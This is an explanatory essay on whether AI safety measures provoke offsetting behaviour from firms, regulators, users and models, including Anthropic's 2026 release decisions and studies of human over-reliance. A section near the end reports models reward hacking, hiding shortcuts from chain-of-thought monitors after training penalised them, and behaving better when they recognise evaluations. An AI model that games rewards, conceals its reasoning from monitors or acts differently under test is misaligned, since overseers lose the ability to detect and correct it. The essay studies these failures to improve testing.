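Who gets the safety technique also matters. In the model, making only the leading company safer can reduce the total risk. Making a trailing company safer can also reduce it if the leader is already at the boundary. But if the technique is published for everyone, competition can cancel the gain, although real companies won't all adopt it. Careful companies may accept safeguards that slow them down, while reckless ones ignore those safeguards and pull ahead.

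Rivals' responses can also add to the benefit. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In their model, firms put a larger share of their resources into speed as more competitors enter the race. But if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, the others should slow down too. That commitment is hard to make convincing if the firm can reverse it at any time.

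Safety rules can also provoke a response. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Suppose each earns 2 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the number of units it adds. Each then adds 1 unit, so the product has 2.

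Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 1.6 units of safety. The first company can add nothing and leave the specialist to meet the rule. It then earns 3.2 and spends nothing, whereas before it earned 4 and spent 1, so its profit rises from 3 to 3.2. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it accepts the arrangement, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6. Requiring the first company to add at least 1 unit itself would restore the original level. Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen rules for both companies can do better than no rules.

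### Safety research that brings powerful AI closer

Some safety techniques make models more capable even if developers don't change their plans. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give the example of training on people's preferences, which supporters hope will make models behave as people want. People also prefer smarter models, so this training can increase capability too. Similarly, making a model more truthful partly means making it more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers report a technique's effects on both safety and general capability, and favour techniques that improve safety with little effect on capability.

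This side effect isn't a behavioural response, so it belongs in the fixed-behaviour estimate. The developer may also change its behaviour in response. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention the worry that safety work will create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models earlier. In 2022 they thought many companies plainly lacked serious safety efforts, so they treated this mainly as something to guard against in future.

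A more specific argument, which has circulated among safety researchers since November 2025, is that company leaders may refuse to release a system while it has a problem they can see and understand, but won't wait for a problem they don't know about. Suppose leaders are waiting for a fix that would normally take five years, and a second, hidden problem would take four. Researchers have time to solve both. If somebody finds the first fix in two years, the company releases the system with the hidden problem unsolved. On this view, making leaders aware of the hidden problem would be more useful than speeding up the first fix, since they would then wait for both.

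The argument is weakest in assuming that leaders wait for obvious problems to be solved before release. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders press on despite obvious problems, solving those problems doesn't bring the release forward. Researchers may also need to solve today's problems to gain the skills for harder ones. The argument is also an example of Hirschman's perversity thesis, which people can use against almost any improvement.

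Philosophers have produced the most sweeping version. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will only help her to fall from higher up, so it would be kinder to refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

1. AI will eventually suffer a safety failure, by which they mean an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
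2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't make AI safer. They present this as a puzzle and ask readers who dislike the conclusion to say which premise is false.

Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. They argue that even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, danger would eventually get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the worse the failure would be.

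Others reject the second premise, arguing that we could limit the damage when AI fails. The philosophers answer that undoing damage is much harder than causing it, and that measures to limit damage may also delay the failure. They make an exception for measures that work like handles on the rock face, which help the climber up but also give her something to grab when she slips.

Another group considers what happens after the first failure. Suppose a terrorist is going to attack a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. We should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be a bigger one. Cappelen and colleagues accept this when the later attacks are certain to happen anyway. They argue that nobody can be sure of this with AI, and that a good safety record might attract money that makes the final disaster happen sooner.

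The argument's main weakness seems to be its first premise. Suppose an unprotected system is certain to fail and do 10 units of damage, while a protected one fails only half the time but does 15 units when it fails. Protection lowers the expected damage from 10 to 7.5, so it is worthwhile. To make failure certain again, the philosophers have to assume that AI keeps getting more powerful indefinitely and that nobody ever stops it. If developers are willing to stop at some point, they are better off with the protection.

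### What Anthropic did in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, so the caution had some basis. The decision made it harder to say that AI developers weren't holding back, which had been easy to say for years.

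On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company went from a restricted release to a general one in two months, and the safeguards were the main difference it pointed to.

The US government soon made Fable's availability depend on its safeguards too. It forced the model offline. According to *AI #173*, a newsletter from that month, the government said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards. *AI #173* called this impossible, because the skills needed to write secure code can't be separated that finely from the skills needed to attack it. Fable was back online by 1 July.

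In November, Anthropic announced that it was holding back again. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, argued for slowing down. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the essay's statement that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests. The company had found these filters not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

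Anthropic is now holding back models that it could sell, and it has said what would lead it to release them. A better misuse filter will probably bring the next release forward, which is the behavioural response in the single-lab model.

The restraint is still fairly small. Anthropic also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since research continues during the delay. In a separate experiment, the company waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research. If it kept doing this, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

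A better misuse filter can therefore speed up public releases, but companies have far fewer limits on internal use to relax, and the risk of misuse might not be the reason for those limits. Such a filter mainly guards against customers with bad intentions and does far less to stop a company losing control of a model it uses for its own research.

The motives for holding back are also unclear. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could replace Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The company may have considered the model too dangerous to release, or it may have designed it only for internal work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the pause may not have cost the company much.

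One company's decisions can't show what the whole industry does. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that good practice will still spread because job candidates, customers and the press reward it. He recalls that rivals became much more interested in a practice, "almost without fail", once a few recruits had told them it was why they chose Anthropic. If that interest leads rivals to adopt the practice, safety work has a benefit that the single-lab model leaves out, but the evidence is his own recollection.

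### Should safety buy speed?

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes three things that could keep AI development safe: better safety techniques, better estimates of the risk, and the ability to hold capability back. Risk compensation would occur if better safety techniques led developers to hold capability back less. Whether this happens depends partly on the rules that governments choose.

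One approach is to block a model until its developer has made matching improvements in safety. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. It uses the behavioural response deliberately, by letting developers go faster only if they improve safety. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under pressure to let development continue, auditors might approve weak arguments, and companies would carry on as before with official approval. They would then be in the position of the lab in the single-lab model that has S = 2 but believes it has S = 4.

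Another approach is to limit capability work however good the safety work is. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing power a company may spend on making its models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by a year. Like the cap of C = 3, this limit wouldn't rise as safety improved, but it would slow the growth of capability rather than stop it. The drawback is that it would also hold back a company that really had solved its safety problems.

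### Did the safeguards increase the risk?

A safeguard that lets a company release a model may have served its purpose. Anthropic built Fable's safeguards so that people could use a powerful model with less danger, and people used it. The release alone doesn't show that the total risk went up.

The same filter can increase or reduce the number of dangerous answers people receive, depending on what would have happened without it. Suppose people would send a publicly available model a million dangerous requests a year, and a filter stops all but 10,000 of them. If the company would otherwise have kept the model from the public, the filter has led to 10,000 answers that nobody would have received. If competition would have forced the company to release the model anyway, the filter has prevented 990,000. If a rival was about to release an equally capable model with no filter, the 10,000 may make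 little difference.

To tell whether a safeguard led a company to take more risks, we would need to know what the company would have done without it. Its internal records might show this, but memories and motives change once a product is on sale. It would be better if companies published, before testing a safeguard, what they would release if it worked and what they would release if it failed. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Johnson describes as "employee-like access", and they could keep such a record.

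We would also need figures for the harm itself, such as successful cyberattacks that investigators trace to each model. A count of blocked requests wouldn't show how many harmful requests got through, just as TikTok's count of violations didn't show how many harmful videos it had missed. A company could give customers access to a new model in random order, so that researchers could compare misuse among those who had it with misuse among those still waiting. That comparison would miss attacks by people who used a rival's model instead, so someone would also have to track rivals' releases and safeguards.

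The most informative figure might be the estimated risk remaining at each release. If safeguards keep improving while that estimate stays the same, the company is turning all of its safety gains into capability. A rule of releasing any model whose risk falls below a fixed threshold encourages this, because it works much like the thermostat Wilde thought drivers had in their heads. If the remaining risk falls from one release to the next, some of the safety gain remains, at least for each model. Total risk could still rise if the company released more models or many more people used them.

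## Do AI safety tests allow for how users, attackers and models respond?

AI companies judge whether a model is safe enough to release mainly by testing it, often before any customer has used it. But customers may check the model's work less carefully once they trust it, and penalising a model for bad behaviour may teach it to continue the behaviour without mentioning it. A test that measures only the model, under conditions its developer chose, leaves out these responses, so the resulting estimate assumes that behaviour stays fixed.

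### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with users in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that engineers automate a factory or a cockpit because they think the human operator is unreliable, but then expect the same operator to watch the automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong.

Operators who only watch lose the skills they need for taking over, and they also stop watching closely. Experiments dating back to 1950 had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep looking for something that hardly ever happens. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems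 may need the most investment in operator training.

Some operators reacted in the opposite way. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a similar reaction in workshops where people oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most participants began by trying to grade every test themselves. But they were new to the system, and Bainbridge worried mainly about people who had seen a system work well for a long time.

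### When a better AI lets more errors through

Suppose an AI gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, and a person checking its work catches 80% of the errors. The developer then cuts the AI's error rate to 4%.

| | AI's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| New AI, same checking | 4% | 80% | 0.8% |
| New AI, less careful checking | 4% | 60% | 1.6% |
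| New AI, no checking | 4% | 0% | 4% |

If the person becomes less careful and catches only 60% of the errors, the offset is about 67%. If the person stops checking, twice as many errors get through as before, even though the AI is much better. Stopping is harmless only if the AI's own error rate falls below 2%, the rate that the old AI and its checker achieved together.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for measuring people and AI together, and notes that such measurements are "largely absent" from tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The paper warns about complacency, but its table of projected benefits leaves it out, keeping human accuracy at 80% while the AI's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. If the two make mistakes independently, the chance that both miss a hazard falls from 8% (0.2 × 0.4) to 6% (0.2 × 0.3). A drop in human accuracy to about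 73% would cancel that gain.

Checking less can be sensible, since a check that rarely finds anything may not be worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows this in a test with AI reviewers instead of people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked another AI's drafts, and nine lookups were enough to check every line. In one experiment, it caught 32% of defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

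In 120 further reviews, the prompt truthfully stated how often the drafts contained errors. In 96% of these, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. It switched from none to all nine at a stated error rate between 2% and 5%, close to the point where the costs given in the prompt made checking worthwhile. So improving the drafts from a 5% error rate to 2% would have let more errors reach the reader, because the reviewer would have stopped checking. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure.

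People probably cut back on checking more gradually than this, since they seldom know the error rate and differ in how they weigh the effort of checking against the risk of missing an error. Employers may also find it hard to keep them checking. Suppose a careful check takes a dollar's worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, and the reviewer gets a bonus only if the final answer is right. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $12.50 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong once in a thousand answers, the bonus has to be at least $1,250, because a reviewer who never checks will nearly always get it anyway.

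Bastani and Cachon described a version of this problem in 2025. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI improves. An employer could plant known errors and pay people for finding them. But Bainbridge had warned against deliberately making a system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

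Better AI can also increase the amount of work that people have to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5).

### How well do people check AI?

Experiments show that people often miss AI errors, but most of these experiments don't vary the AI's accuracy, so they can't show directly whether people check a more accurate AI less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

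In a 2023 experiment on reading mammograms, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when a supposed AI suggested the right answer, but in only 19.8% when it suggested a wrong one. These figures show that wrong suggestions are dangerous, but both come from radiologists who were given a suggestion, so they don't show how the same radiologists would have done without one. *The Institutional Window* (2026) nevertheless cites them as evidence that AI suggestions degrade judgement.

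Confidence is a poor guide to whether people are checking well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing an AI that wrote software. They felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display designed to state what a task required and what the AI had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate.

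There is also some evidence for the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites a study of students who had practised with AI. In an exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never used it.

*The Institutional Window* includes a simple model of how skill is lost. People gain skill when they work on a case themselves and the AI gets it wrong, and they lose skill when they leave cases to the AI. To keep their skill, they must stay engaged in at least this share of cases:

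minimum share = forgetting rate / (learning rate × AI failure rate + forgetting rate)

If the learning rate is ten times the forgetting rate, people need to stay engaged in 50% of cases with an AI that fails 10% of the time, and in 91% of cases with one that fails 1% of the time. A more reliable AI gives people less to learn from, so they have to do more of the work themselves to stay in practice.

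However, that result assumes people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. The paper shows that the required share still rises with reliability as long as people learn less from correct answers than from failures. But if they learn half as much, the required shares in the same example are about 15% and 17%, which would give a hospital little reason to worry.

Human checking can also work well with AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing court cases that a claimant can win because the other side never responds.

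Across 204 paired comparisons, people with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people without it, and 24% to 34% faster. As in the PROUD trial of PrEP, these results already include the effect of any added carelessness among people who had the tool. The tool gave citations, which may be why it worked. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than doing the task alone.

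### Do warning labels make people check?

Developers could try to restore people's attention with labels. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool for two weeks. A second AI read each answer and flagged problems such as flattery or unjustified certainty. Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of the possible harms, but this did not necessarily visibly change their behaviour.

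The tool also tells users when it has found no issues, which could make them trust an answer too much. Pennycook's participants similarly gave more credit to headlines without a warning.

Some uncertainty labels may even discourage people from checking an AI's answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could follow links to verify the answer. Those who saw uncertainty labels on individual relations in the answer were less likely to click the links than those who saw none. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised the key information. A single label for the whole answer worked better, with about twice the odds that people reported using the links.

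*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that showing an AI-written explanation beside an answer made people rely on the AI more, while showing passages from the source document made them rely on it less. Both helped people judge answers more efficiently, and neither made their judgements less accurate overall.

Click counts can overstate how carefully people check. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but participants still agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong.

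### Cars that steer themselves while the driver watches

Driver-assistance systems put many drivers in the position of Bainbridge's operators. The car steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, and the driver has to watch the road and take over if necessary.

In a study published in 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed 20 volunteers for about a month. Half of them drove a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. By the end of the month, these ten drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking their hands off the wheel. The sample was tiny, but the drivers' behaviour changed while the car stayed the same, as Bainbridge would have expected.

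In 2024 the IIHS reported little evidence from crash and insurance records that partial driving automation prevents crashes. Its earlier research found that automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by about half. Inattention may explain some of the difference, because partial automation gives drivers the job of supervising while emergency braking leaves them driving. But steering assistance might prevent few crashes even with an alert driver. Without an estimate of how many it would prevent in that case, nobody can calculate how much of the benefit inattention offsets.

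Carmakers almost certainly knew that drivers pay less attention when a system helps them drive, since those systems warn drivers who stop paying attention. AI developers have no excuse for not knowing about this response either, forty years after Bainbridge's paper. If they measure an AI's accuracy and assume that people will keep checking its output as carefully as before, their test leaves the response out. There is too little evidence to say how often companies base decisions on that assumption, or whether any company has measured a loss of attention and disregarded it.

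### Penalising what a model writes

Attackers adapt on purpose, so defences tested only on fixed attacks look stronger than they are. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) therefore recommends considering how behaviour changes after a safeguard is introduced.

Models can respond to a safeguard too, because training changes what they do. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, or have another model read it, to look for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a monitor caught these shortcuts much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

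Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe Google's approach to making its Gemini 4 Argon model safe. Google also disclosed a small training run, separate from any model it released, that had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
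|---|---|
| Words related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the words would have thought the problem was going away. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it didn't mention would have risen roughly fourfold, from about 11 to 46. The number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so most of the 61% fall must have come from the model using fewer telltale words per shortcut.

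In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty, where it did affect the reasoning, was why the model stopped mentioning shortcuts. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because models may find more of them as training continues anyway.

A simple example shows why the silence develops. Suppose honest work earns an average of 6 points, because it sometimes fails, and a shortcut earns 10. A penalty takes away 5 points if the reasoning mentions the shortcut:

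- Honest work earns 6.
- A shortcut that the model mentions earns 5.
- A shortcut that it doesn't mention earns 10.

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so it favours the unmentioned shortcut. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, just as bacteria can evolve resistance to penicillin without intending to.

The penalty also makes reasoning that mentions no shortcut weaker evidence that the model took none. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 200 of 1,000 tasks. If it leaves 11.2% of them unmentioned, about 22 of the 822 tasks with clean reasoning involve a shortcut, or roughly 3%. If it leaves 36.4% unmentioned, about 73 of 873 do, or 8%. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, meaning that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The Lucas critique is closely related, since the link between what the model wrote and whether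 it took a shortcut held only while nothing penalised what it wrote.

Safety researchers had expected this response since at least 2023. In 2025, OpenAI demonstrated it and advised against penalising reasoning in this way. Google does not do so intentionally, and cited its accident to illustrate why. Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the system that scored it. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models, one of which had already had a separate error of the same kind.

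These accidents don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of failure. The developers knew about the response and thought it mattered, but their procedures didn't prevent the conditions that produce it. More research on Goodhart's law would help very little, but automatic checks on what the scoring system can access might help a lot.

Models can also respond to the test itself. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, report that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. If a model behaves better when the situation looks like a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

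### What the tests cover

In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues reviewed safety evaluations of generative AI. They found that most tested the model itself, and that few looked at how people interact with it or how it affects society.

Developers now test for some responses in detail. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on monitoring after launch, how well safeguards withstand attackers, whether the model could manipulate people, and whether it recognises evaluations or deliberately underperforms in them. These topics involve users, attackers and models, but testing whether a model can manipulate people doesn't show whether users stop checking its work.

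That difference matters because many organisations rely on people to catch mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, however, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

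Critics think the field still concentrates too much on the model. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) classify alignment training, benchmarks, filters and attempts to provoke known failures as work on components. They argue that safety depends on how a component interacts with people, organisations and incentives, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had worked well in a military tanker but had not told pilots about key differences in the airliner's version, and fatal crashes followed.

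The criticism that technical communities underestimate behavioural responses applies more to how AI safety researchers treat users than to how they treat models. They have spent years studying systems that adapt to oversight and measures that fail under pressure, and companies now use some of that theory in their tests. Kroll and colleagues reject the framing of risk "from AI" as a distraction from how real systems fail. Rejecting it makes it easy to miss the Google case, where the training process and the model's response to it were a large part of the problem.

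Counting accidents won't show how much less attentive people have become. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) searched 1,339 reported AI incidents for cases where people had relied on AI without adequate checking. Such a search can find examples but can't show how common they are, because hardly anyone reports errors that were caught or went unnoticed.

A better test would randomly give people more or less accurate versions of an AI, let them work with it for several months, and count the errors they miss. It should last long enough for habits to form, since the Volvo drivers' behaviour changed over a month. Researchers could test remedies the same way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people regularly do their work without AI, much as Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control every shift. Companies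 would then have to decide whether the errors avoided were worth the time, and a record of that decision would show whether they had taken users' responses into account.
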